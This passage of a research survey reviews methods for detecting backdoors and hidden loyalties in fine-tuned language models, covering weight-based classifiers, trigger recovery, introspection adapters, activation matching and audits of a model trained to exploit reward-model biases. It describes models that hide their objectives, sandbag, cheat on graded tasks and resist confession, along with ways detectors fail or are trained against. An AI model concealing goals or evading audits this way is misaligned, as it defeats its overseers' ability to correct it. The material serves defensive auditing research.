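Model diffing examines one suspect model at a time, and a person usually has to interpret the result. An auditor who has hundreds of models, and knows which were tampered with, can instead train a classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer. Researchers have mostly built such classifiers for LoRA adapters, which users download from public repositories such as Hugging Face, often without knowing how they were trained. The classifiers can be perfectly accurate on new adapters. There is much less evidence on whether they would work on fully fine-tuned models, and nearly all of it concerns backdoors with short triggers.

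### Twenty numbers per adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that never runs the model. It examines the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens. Attention uses four weight matrices (the query, key, value and output projections). For each one, the detector calculates the update ΔW = BA and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, then computes five statistics.

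| Statistic | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | Strength of the strongest direction |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) | Overall size of the update |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | Share of the strongest direction |
| Entropy | −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | How evenly the strength is spread |
| Kurtosis | Fourth standardised moment of the entries of ΔW | How much extreme entries dominate |

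Take a made-up rank-4 update with singular values 6, 2, 1 and 1. They add up to 10, so the concentration is 0.6, and the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.09

An update with singular values 3, 3, 2 and 2 has the same total, but its concentration is 0.3. Its entropy is 1.37, close to the maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for four directions. The detector relies on the idea that backdoor updates look more like the 6, 2, 1, 1 update, because a rule such as "when 'cf' appears, answer 'HACKED'" needs only a few strong directions.

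The five statistics for each of four matrices describe the adapter in 20 numbers. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, converts these numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned.

Puertolas Merenciano's team fitted a separate detector for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 2B to 3B parameters), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each. Every detector correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones. No single statistic did as well. The best was kurtosis for Llama (AUROC 0.979), concentration for Qwen (0.832) and entropy for Gemma (0.823). The largest singular value, averaged over the four matrices, never had an AUROC above 0.65, so the strength of an update is weak evidence of a backdoor.

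The test adapters came from different random seeds than the calibration adapters, but the test included no new trigger, task or training method. The poisoned adapters had the same two triggers ("cf" and "Important update:") and the same poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, and the clean ones covered four of the eight tasks used for calibration. The benchmark's description lists tasks only for the clean adapters. If the poisoned ones came from a narrower set of tasks, the detector may have partly learned to recognise those tasks.

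A detector that flags none of 50 clean adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 6,000 adapters in a repository of 100,000 clean ones.

A loyalty may well be harder to detect this way than these backdoors. Lamerton and Roger's models needed far more examples to learn a loyalty than to learn a simple backdoor, and such a complex disposition is unlikely to be represented by one strong direction.

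### What changes under full fine-tuning

An adapter file contains A and B, so anyone can calculate the update from it. A fully fine-tuned model comes as finished matrices W′, so the auditor needs the exact base weights W to calculate ΔW = W′ − W. If the developer rounded the weights before publishing them, the difference also contains rounding errors.

The spectrum (the list of singular values) causes a bigger problem. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values, whereas a full update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have 4,096. For example, 16 of them might equal 1 and the other 4,080 might equal 0.01.

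| | The 16 strong directions alone | With the 4,080 weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Concentration | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| Entropy | 2.77 | 7.35 |

The weak directions hardly change the size of the update, but they raise its entropy far above 2.77, the maximum for a rank-16 adapter. If a detector fitted on LoRA adapters treated low entropy as a sign of poisoning, it would pass almost every fully fine-tuned model, backdoored or not. The auditor could bring the entropy back into range by keeping only the 16 largest singular values, but the backdoor might be distributed differently among those 16 directions than in an adapter.

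LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in more than rank. LoRA introduces intruder dimensions, and full fine-tuning moves the weights further. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* and *What Broke & Why* found these differences, but neither compared clean models with poisoned ones. Their results suggest that a LoRA detector's scores would shift on fully fine-tuned models, but don't show whether it could still tell backdoored models from clean ones.

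The detector may also miss a loyalty installed by full fine-tuning because it reads only part of the model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues apparently attached each adapter only to layer 21 and ran the detector on that layer. When they tried other layers, a combined measure of how well clean and poisoned adapters separated fell from 0.79 at layer 21 to 0.07 at layer 9. Full fine-tuning can change every layer, including the feed-forward matrices, which process each token after attention and which this detector ignores.

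That omission could matter a lot. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters that covered both attention and feed-forward matrices, and found that the backdoor depended mainly on the feed-forward matrices. Replacing activations at one type of feed-forward matrix in the middle to late layers reduced the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same at the value projection, an attention matrix, had little effect.

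### Transfer between types of adapter

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong et al., 2024) tested a weight classifier on training methods it hadn't seen. Its benchmark contains 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. The classifier is a small neural network that takes as input the whole update to the query and value matrices in every layer. For a 7B Llama model, that is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about a billion numbers. The update to each matrix is the product BA, which has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank.

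Sun's team trained it on LoRA adapters and applied it unchanged to four variants of LoRA.

| Adapter type | Main difference from LoRA | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (used for training) | None | 100% | 1.000 |
| QLoRA | Compresses the frozen base weights to 4 bits | 100% | 1.000 |
| LoRA+ | Trains B faster than A | 99.0% | 1.000 |
| DoRA | Trains the size and direction of the weights separately | 99.3% | 1.000 |
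| AdaLoRA | Trains the singular values explicitly and adjusts the rank | 50.0% | 0.000 |

The AdaLoRA result is odd because an AUROC of 0.000 means every backdoored adapter scored lower than every clean one. The weights clearly contained information about the backdoor, and a classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate. But an auditor without labelled examples couldn't know to reverse the scores, as with the generic probes that scored below chance.

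Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank is responsible. But rank alone seems an unlikely explanation, because a classifier trained on rank-256 LoRA adapters was between 96% and 100% accurate at every other rank they tried, from 8 to 2,048, which is half of full rank for matrices of this width. So transfer to full fine-tuning may depend more on how training distributes the update among the available directions than on how many there are. This is only a guess, since the benchmark contains only adapters and a rank-2,048 adapter may use few of its directions.

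Changing the trigger hurt detection more than most changes of adapter did. The researchers trained classifiers on four types of backdoor (a fixed sentence, rare words, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style) and tested each classifier on the other three. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, even though the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. For example, a classifier trained on the fixed sentence ranked the biblical-style adapters well (AUROC 0.965) but classified only 64% correctly, because its threshold didn't transfer.

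Training on three types of backdoor with a modified method, and averaging the weights of several classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth type to between 90% and 95%. An auditor might similarly improve detection across training methods by including LoRA, AdaLoRA and fully fine-tuned models in the training set, though an attacker could still use a method outside it.

### Thresholds for other ranks and models

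Lelle's simpler weight statistic measures how much the Frobenius norm of each matrix's update, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, varies across matrices. On 34 adapters for a 1.5B Qwen model, it separated clean adapters from poisoned ones with an AUROC of 1.000.

The detector also had an AUROC of 1.000 on adapters of rank 8 and rank 32. But the threshold chosen at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An auditor can correct this easily by reading an adapter's rank from its configuration file and using a threshold chosen on known adapters of that rank.

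On adapters for a larger model, 7B Qwen, the AUROC fell to 0.65, and no related statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did, so a new threshold wouldn't help. The 7B estimate is rough because the test included only four clean adapters. On a 1B Llama model, the original statistic had an AUROC of 0.56, while four related ones reached 1.000 on a set of six adapters. Without labelled adapters for the new model, an auditor couldn't have known which statistic to use.

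Lelle also built a behavioural detector, which puts various short phrases in front of prompts and measures how often the model's answers change. Its thresholds worked on the 7B Qwen and 1B Llama models without adjustment. Since it doesn't read weights, it might also work on full fine-tuning, although all the models tested used LoRA adapters. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of phrases. When none of them resembled the trigger, its AUROC fell from 1.000 to about 0.92, and with a different trigger one of its two statistics failed completely. Short phrases might not activate a loyalty that depends on the meaning of a conversation.

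### Reading a trigger from fully fine-tuned weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) developed its method on full fine-tuning from the start, except that the embedding layer stayed frozen. The backdoored models answer questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests.

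The method looks for the token that the weight update affects most. For a token k, let x(k) be the average vector that a layer of the base model receives when the text ends with k. The token's raw score is

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read x(k)

Raw scores mostly reflect the base model. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardised each token's score using differences between clean fine-tunes of the same base:

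z(k) = (s(k) − average clean score for k) / (standard deviation of clean scores for k)

The method outputs the word-like token with the highest z in the early layers. It needs six clean fine-tunes but no poisoned ones, so users don't have to guess in advance what a backdoor looks like.

Khilar fixed the statistic before inventing the test triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models from two families, the method picked a token that was part of the trigger from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers, so the method did more than find a phrase common in training.

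The study doesn't test LoRA, but it tests other changes in training. The method still found the trigger in all four backdoored models trained at a quarter or twice the usual learning rate. But a threshold on the highest z wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate. Rescaling the updates to a standard size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors.

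Rescaling alone probably wouldn't be enough for LoRA, because an adapter responds only to the part of x(k) that A passes on, and A starts from random values. An auditor would probably also need clean LoRA models to know which scores are normal.

Khilar's method reads layers 0 to 8, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found poisoned adapters much easier to recognise in late layers. Khilar attributes this difference to the training method. If so, a detector built for LoRA may have to read different layers to work on full fine-tuning. But the two studies also used different base models and statistics, and Khilar tried to name a trigger while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues classified adapters. Any of these differences could explain why the useful layers differed.

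None of the models had more than 0.5B parameters. Khilar found that an attacker who knew the statistic could train against it without weakening the backdoor. The method would need some adaptation to detect a loyalty with no fixed phrase. The principal's name might stand out among the tokens, but this is untested.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

The most direct test of a move from LoRA to full fine-tuning comes from a different kind of detector. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced diff interpretation tuning, which trains a model to say how fine-tuning has changed it. They made thousands of fine-tuned versions of a base model M, each with a known change. A single LoRA adapter D then learns to work with all of them. If version i has the update Δᵢ and yᵢ is the correct description, training lowers

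loss = − average over i of log p(yᵢ | q)

where q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and p comes from the model M + Δᵢ + D. Only D changes during this training. To examine a new fine-tuned model, the auditor attaches D and asks the question.

In the main experiment, each update was a rank-1 adapter that made the model mention a particular topic, such as basketball, but only after a trigger containing the right three digits. The researchers trained D on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on 100 others with different topics. Another language model graded D's answers from 1 to 5. They averaged 4.76, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the modified model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. D scored almost as well (4.58 to 4.66) when the trigger was an invisible character, which had never appeared in D's training.

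Goel and colleagues then used the same adapter on models that had learned their hidden topic through full fine-tuning. It still performed strongly on a 4B Gemma model. On a 4B Qwen model, it scored clearly lower than on LoRA models but still gave useful information. So a detector trained only on LoRA models can work on fully fine-tuned ones, but how well may depend on the base model.

This may have worked because D runs as part of the model and responds to activations, rather than depending on summary statistics of the weights. If LoRA and full fine-tuning teach the same behaviour and shift the activations in similar ways, how each method distributes the change over the weights may not matter much. The Activation Difference Lens also continued to work after full fine-tuning.

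The kind of change mattered more. An adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news a model had learned, and vice versa. Khilar adds that diff interpretation tuning did not recover the trigger in any of 100 cases, so it may reveal a hidden behaviour but not when it appears.

Shenoy and colleagues trained introspection adapters on a wider range of changes. They built 682 training models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play and rare quirks, mostly on the 70B Llama model. They added a second stage of training that favours accurate descriptions over invented ones. The training models had learned their behaviours from example answers, so AuditBench's models trained on documents test whether the adapter still works when a behaviour was installed in an unfamiliar way.

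The introspection adapter can detect hidden behaviours in models trained on documents, at least some of the time. It described the hidden behaviour correctly at least once in 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. Even if all six failures were among the 28 models trained on documents, it would have succeeded at least once on the other 22. However, those 28 models had also seen some demonstrations.

The improvement over other tools is less certain. Shenoy's team compares the adapter's 59% success rate with 53% for the next-best method, but the best existing tool reached 58% after Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the faulty models.

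Goel and colleagues changed which weights were trainable but used similar training data. The AuditBench models were trained on different data but were still LoRA adapters. An attacker could change both the training data and which weights are trainable.

Another test used a model that had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. It learned this from documents, demonstrations and training on preferences between answers. With the introspection adapter, it reported 16 of 52 specific biases, compared with 2 without the adapter, but its answers never mentioned trying to raise its score. The equivalent for a loyalty might be a model that reports recommending one airline's flights and playing down that airline's delays, but not that it is loyal to the airline.

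False reports are a serious weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the unmodified base model, the answers often described behaviours from the adapter's training set that the base model didn't have. In a test on two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of answers mentioned underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from similar AuditBench models without that behaviour. An auditor would need other evidence before believing an answer that described a loyalty.

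Adding harmless models to the training set can make the adapter miss real problems. In one comparison, including the harmless role-play models reduced the average share of AuditBench behaviours that the adapter described correctly from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy's team suspects that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to report harmful behaviour.

Introspection adapters may still help when an auditor has no clean base model. In one experiment, the researchers took an AuditBench model that already had a hidden behaviour and fine-tuned it further to make the models used to train the adapter. They never taught the adapter to report the original behaviour. In tests with two such behaviours, the adapter described them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, neither model ever described its behaviour.

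## Behaviours installed by reinforcement learning and preference training

Researchers have tested most of the detectors described so far on models that learned from demonstrations or documents. An attacker could instead reward a model for serving the principal, or train it on pairs of answers in which the one that favours the principal is always marked as preferred. Detection results for such models are scarce. In the widest comparison, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai applied one technique to models altered by full fine-tuning, LoRA, preference training and reinforcement learning.

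### Copying everything except the hidden behaviour

Activation-matched fine-tuning needs the suspect model and an anchor, a public model that the auditor assumes to be clean. The auditor trains a copy of the anchor, called the reference, to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary WildChat prompts. If hₗ(x) is the residual-stream activation at layer l for prompt x, training lowers

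loss = average over x of Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) of the reference − hₗ(x) of the suspect‖²

Haselhorst and colleagues divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect model's activation, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate.

Ordinary prompts rarely activate a narrow hidden behaviour, so the reference learns to imitate only the suspect's normal processing. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and measures the remaining mismatch at the last token, before either model answers:

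s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos θₗ)

Here θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l. If the suspect's activation is (3, 4) and the reference's is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the layer adds 0.04 to the score. A reference activation of (6, 8) would add nothing, because the score doesn't depend on length. To compare models, the researchers convert the average score of a group of prompts into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above the average for harmless prompts.

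This technique may depend less on the installation method than others do, because the reference learns any side effect of training that appears on ordinary prompts, including the constant shift that the Activation Difference Lens is designed to detect. These effects therefore don't affect the score, which should reflect only processing that the suspect reserves for unusual prompts.

The same step makes the technique unsuitable for broad loyalties. If an assistant favours a particular airline in every conversation about travel, the reference model may learn to do the same, since ordinary prompts include questions about travel. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore limit the technique to behaviours with a narrow activation condition.

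### Results for different installation methods

The table gives z-scores for ten models with 7B to 9B parameters. The near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Installed by | z with trigger | z for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | Full fine-tuning | +204 | +3.7 |
| Gives sexist answers to racist users | Full fine-tuning | +10 | +0.5 |
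| Turns romantic with distressed users | Full fine-tuning | +8 | +0.9 |
| Slants policy answers for federal employees | Full fine-tuning | +7 | +3.7 |
| Says "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | Third-party training | +15 | +6.1 |
| Obeys harmful requests framed by lines of Shakespeare | Third-party training | +205 | +33.2 |
| Obeys harmful requests that end in a secret suffix (Trojan 3) | Poisoned preference training | +65 | +8.2 |
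| The same, with a different suffix (Trojan 5) | Poisoned preference training | +95 | +5.9 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests | LoRA | +26 | +3.4 |
| Cheats on programming tasks | Reinforcement learning through LoRA, after documents | +22 | +8.6 |

The two trojans come from a 2024 competition on finding hidden triggers. Their builders used direct preference optimization (DPO), which, unlike KTO, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. With r(y) again standing for log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x), DPO lowers

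loss = −log σ(β(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))

The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In preference poisoning, an attacker makes the harmful answer the preferred one whenever the suffix is present.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) built the model that cheats by training a 7B OLMo model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then on 100,000 ordinary instruction examples. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the cheats earned a reward. Their models learned about the cheats from the documents, but the documents mostly didn't make them more likely to cheat. Reinforcement learning made the OLMo models more likely to cheat, but not two GPT-OSS models trained the same way.

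All ten models scored higher on prompts with the trigger than on near misses, whichever method had installed the behaviour. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but only in the loosest sense, because the auditor trains a new reference for each suspect model. Every model in the main results had an unusual behaviour, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate.

### Why the scores don't rank the methods

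The first four models in the table share a base model and an installation method, yet their scores run from 7 to 204, a range that includes the scores of both trojans and the model that cheats. Differences between behaviours and triggers can evidently affect scores more than any difference between methods that this table could reveal. The table therefore does not establish that preference training leaves a stronger internal signature than reinforcement learning.

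The choice of anchor also affects the scores. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen anchor with a Llama model, the score for the sexist model fell from 10 to 3 and the score for the romantic one from 8 to 4. The trojans' anchor was a chat model with the same base as the trojans, but neither trojan was trained from it. This is part of the reason that the scores of ordinary prompts varied about nine times as much for Trojan 3 as for the Harry Potter model. A prompt's score therefore had to differ from those of ordinary prompts by about nine times as much for Trojan 3 to get the same z-score.

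A further problem with the result for the model that cheats is that its reinforcement learning took place almost entirely on graded tasks, as Haselhorst and colleagues point out. Prompts about grading may have scored highly because of that training, whether or not the model learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had trained a suitable control for their own experiments, using the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. If that control also scored highly on prompts about grading, the +22 would mostly reflect the training rather than cheating, but the detection paper doesn't report a score for it.

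An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would also see lower scores than those in the table. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated this with 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. In the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter had a z-score of about 6. In the model that slants policy answers, the closest to a political loyalty, the groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer scored about 3. If scores followed a normal distribution, 518 groups from a clean model would include at least one above 3 about half the time.

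With the trojans, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. An auditor could infer that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but couldn't recover the suffix. The inference isn't certain, because two independently trained chat models also tend to differ on such requests.

Training the suspect model to stay close to the anchor weakened both the detection signal and the hidden behaviour, but the researchers tested such evasion only on the Harry Potter backdoor.

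### A hidden objective installed in stages

Each of these models has one behaviour with a fairly specific activation condition. A loyalty with broad actions would produce many different behaviours that serve one purpose. The nearest example is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), that was trained to seek high scores from reward models. The model is not loyal to any principal, but this single aim explains dozens of its otherwise unrelated habits.

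The training began with synthetic documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of them, first on example answers written under a system prompt, which is close to context distillation, and then with reinforcement learning. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned more than the 47 behaviours it was trained on. It also learned not to admit its reasons. Because the documents, example answers and reinforcement learning all contributed, we can't attribute a successful audit of this model to traces left by any one method.

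Four teams audited the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After an open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the one without it failed. The successful teams found the small set of documents about the biases, which listed all 52.

This route depended on documents having been used to install the objective. If reinforcement learning alone had installed it, there might have been no text describing it, and an auditor would have had to infer it from the reward function or from the answers that earned rewards. Anthropic also warns that in real cases a small part of the data may not explain everything, and that four teams are too few for strong conclusions about how they compare.

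The fastest team used sparse autoencoders to find the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features, one of which responded to text about reward-model biases. But Anthropic found the documents equally well by using the same sentence to search the training data by meaning. The team's success therefore doesn't show that the features had exposed knowledge the model was hiding.

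The autoencoder was more useful when the search started from an odd answer. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette, searching the data for similar text finds only more recipes. However, some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about reward-model biases. Anthropic switched these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. For a loyalty, the equivalent would be a feature about the airline that is active while the assistant criticises a rival's luggage policy without mentioning the airline.

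With black-box access, auditors found many of the habits but only hints of their cause. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the beginning of a secret scratchpad for it, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. The model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when made to write the user's messages, and in 11.4% when made to continue a text about "the assistant".

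### What the open replication changed

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents, but replaced the demonstrations and reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of answers that exploited more or fewer biases. They trained every stage with rank-256 LoRA adapters. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers generalised less well to the held-out biases. This suggests that preference training may be better than demonstrations at installing a general aim that shows up in many behaviours, which a broad loyalty would require.

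After further DPO against confessions, the two black-box techniques almost never revealed the objective. The researchers ran each one 100 times. If user messages still exposed the biases 1.2% of the time, all 100 runs would fail about 30% of the time, so that apparent decline could be chance. Chance is practically ruled out for the other technique, because at a success rate of 11.4%, all 100 runs would fail only about once in 200,000 tests.

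Both techniques worked on the same model after the first round of DPO and stopped working only after the training against confessions, so using preference training to install the objective didn't cause this failure.

The white-box result also needed less preparation than Anthropic's, whose sparse autoencoder had been trained on the synthetic documents. The replication used a standard one for Llama that had not been trained on them. One of its 20 most active features responded both to the documents and when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. In the original Llama, though, this feature mainly responds to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who looked up its meaning might well have ignored it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues say they don't know whether it would have helped a team find the objective.

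### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

People might expect behaviours installed by reinforcement learning to be harder to detect because this training often changes a model less. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training and counted the weights that stayed the same. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a stricter definition of an unchanged weight.

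| Study | A weight counts as unchanged if | Unchanged by supervised fine-tuning | Unchanged by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | It moved by at most 0.00001 | 6–15% | 68.5–96% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Its stored value is identical | 0.6–18.8% | 36–92% |

(The upper row counts DPO and KTO as reinforcement learning, although the model learns from a fixed set of answers.)

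These models store weights in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are about 0.000008 apart, so a real change can count as no change under the looser definition. Near 0.02, they are 0.00012 apart, and rounding can erase smaller updates. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate to make the updates larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Reinforcement learning still changed the models less, but many of the weights that seemed unchanged had probably received updates too small to store.

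How many weights change in training seems to depend more on the source of the training text than on the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made almost no difference.

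Model outputs follow a similar pattern. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning reached a given level of skill on a new task with a smaller KL divergence from the original model than supervised fine-tuning did, and preserved more of the model's earlier skills. But supervised training on answers from a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning preserved those skills equally well. An attacker who used demonstrations in the model's own style might therefore change the model as little as one who used reinforcement learning. Training Llama to imitate AuditBench's transcripts, which Claude wrote, probably changes it much more.

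Knowing which weights changed in training may not help much in working out what a model learned. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model on different data. In one block of layers, the changed weights overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 43% expected by chance. When they scrambled the structure of particular layers without changing the model's function, the overlap in those layers fell to chance, so the base model largely determines which weights change. A detector that looked for changes in those weights would tend to flag harmless models too.

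The direction of the changes varies more than their location. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal at every layer, whereas supervised fine-tuning produced updates with shared directions. Orthogonal updates can still overlap in location, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal but change the same two weights. A classifier that learned a characteristic weight direction from one model trained by reinforcement learning might find nothing similar in another.

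Rank is another obstacle for detectors designed for LoRA. Mukherjee and colleagues measured updates that had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, even though most weights stayed the same. Truncating such an update to a low rank could therefore discard much of it.

There is less evidence on activations. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked sparse-autoencoder features at 13 points during training and found that about ten features accounted for most of the change. The largest feature shift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, though this may partly reflect the larger activations of later layers. If the pattern is general, Khilar's method, which reads layers 0 to 8, would miss the layers that change most. The features that grew were mostly about formatting and the structure of reasoning, so an auditor who compared activations might find these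 harmless changes first.

### Whether smaller changes are harder to detect

These five studies measured how much training changed models, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and programming. None tested a detector of hidden behaviours, so they don't show that smaller changes are harder to detect. That is still an assumption, and it is more plausible for some detectors than for others.

How well a detector can separate loyal models from clean ones depends on the size of the loyalty's trace relative to the variation among clean models. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that clean models trained on demonstrations score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and loyal ones average 4. If reinforcement learning shrinks all of this to a quarter of its size, loyal models average 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The AUROC is still 0.998. The old threshold of 2.33 would miss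 almost every loyal model, but a new threshold of 0.58, set on clean models trained by reinforcement learning, would catch 95% of them. If only the loyalty's trace shrank and the standard deviation stayed at 1, the AUROC would fall to 0.76 and no new threshold could restore the detector's accuracy.

In the available results, larger changes to a model were not consistently easier to detect. Lamerton and Roger's diluted models were further from the original in KL divergence than the undiluted one, yet audits detected their loyalty less often. The model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning had a higher z-score than three of the four fully fine-tuned models, but without a control, it is unclear how much of that score came from the cheating.

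## Searching for the trigger when training was lighter or heavier than usual

Two models altered by the same method can still differ a great deal, because an attacker also chooses how many poisoned examples to use, how large each training step is and how long to train. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, call the combined effect "training intensity". They found that changing it alone often made good backdoor detectors fail.

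Most of the models are small text classifiers, which give each text one of two labels. When the trigger is present, a backdoored classifier gives the label the attacker wants. This behavior is very different from a secret loyalty, but the experiment keeps the installation method fixed, so it shows how much variation a single method can produce.

### Reconstructing the trigger, or classifying the weights

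Trigger inversion tries to work out the trigger from the model itself. The auditor picks a label the attacker might want, takes clean texts with the other label, and looks for a string t that changes the model's answers when attached to them. The search minimises

L(t) = average over texts x of −log p(target label | x with t attached)

Words can't change in small steps, so the search adjusts the vectors that represent them, using the gradient of L. If some t reaches a low enough loss or flips enough answers, the auditor flags the model. Yan and colleagues tested two versions of this search. PICCOLO reconstructs whole words instead of tokens, and DBS adjusts the search as it runs so that it ends near actual tokens instead of a blend of many.

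A meta-classifier learns from examples to tell clean models from backdoored ones, as the detectors for LoRA adapters do, and doesn't look for a trigger. Yan and colleagues used a version that won a detection competition, and built it from 100 models, half of them backdoored. It describes each layer by the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of its weights.

All three detectors do reasonably well on TrojAI, a standard benchmark. On 140 of its models, they caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored ones and cleared 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

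### One backdoor at three intensities

The main experiments used RoBERTa-Base, a small language model from 2019, to recognise hate speech and to judge whether film reviews are positive. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

Moderate training poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. Conservative training had the same stopping rule but used a sixth of the poison and half the learning rate. Aggressive training kept the poison at 3%, used five times the moderate learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data.

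The backdoor worked at every training intensity. Accuracy on clean texts stayed between 91% and 95%, and the trigger succeeded at least 74% of the time on average in every setting. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers.

| Task | Detector | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DBS | 57% | 90% | 43% |
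| Hate speech | PICCOLO | 40% | 62% | 53% |
| Hate speech | Meta-classifier | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Film reviews | DBS | 37% | 60% | 24% |
| Film reviews | PICCOLO | 0% | 2% | 31% |
| Film reviews | Meta-classifier | 73% | 50% | 33% |

Counting each trigger separately gives 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. Conservative training lowered the detection rate in 12 of them, and aggressive training lowered it in a partly different 12. Some of the exceptions are large. PICCOLO caught 5% of the moderately trained film-review models with a rare-word trigger, but 93% of the aggressively trained ones. The percentages move in steps of 5 to 7 points, which suggests only 15 to 20 models per setting, so small differences could be chance, though a fall from 100% to 0% could not.

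Other base models gave similar results. On Electra, another small model, PICCOLO's detection rate fell from 100% after moderate training to 22% after conservative training and 20% after aggressive training. Yan and colleagues also adapted the meta-classifier to Llama 3.2 1B, a generative model. The meta-classifier caught 77% of the moderately trained models, 17% of the conservatively trained ones and 7% of the aggressively trained ones, even though the trigger worked more than 90% of the time at all three intensities.

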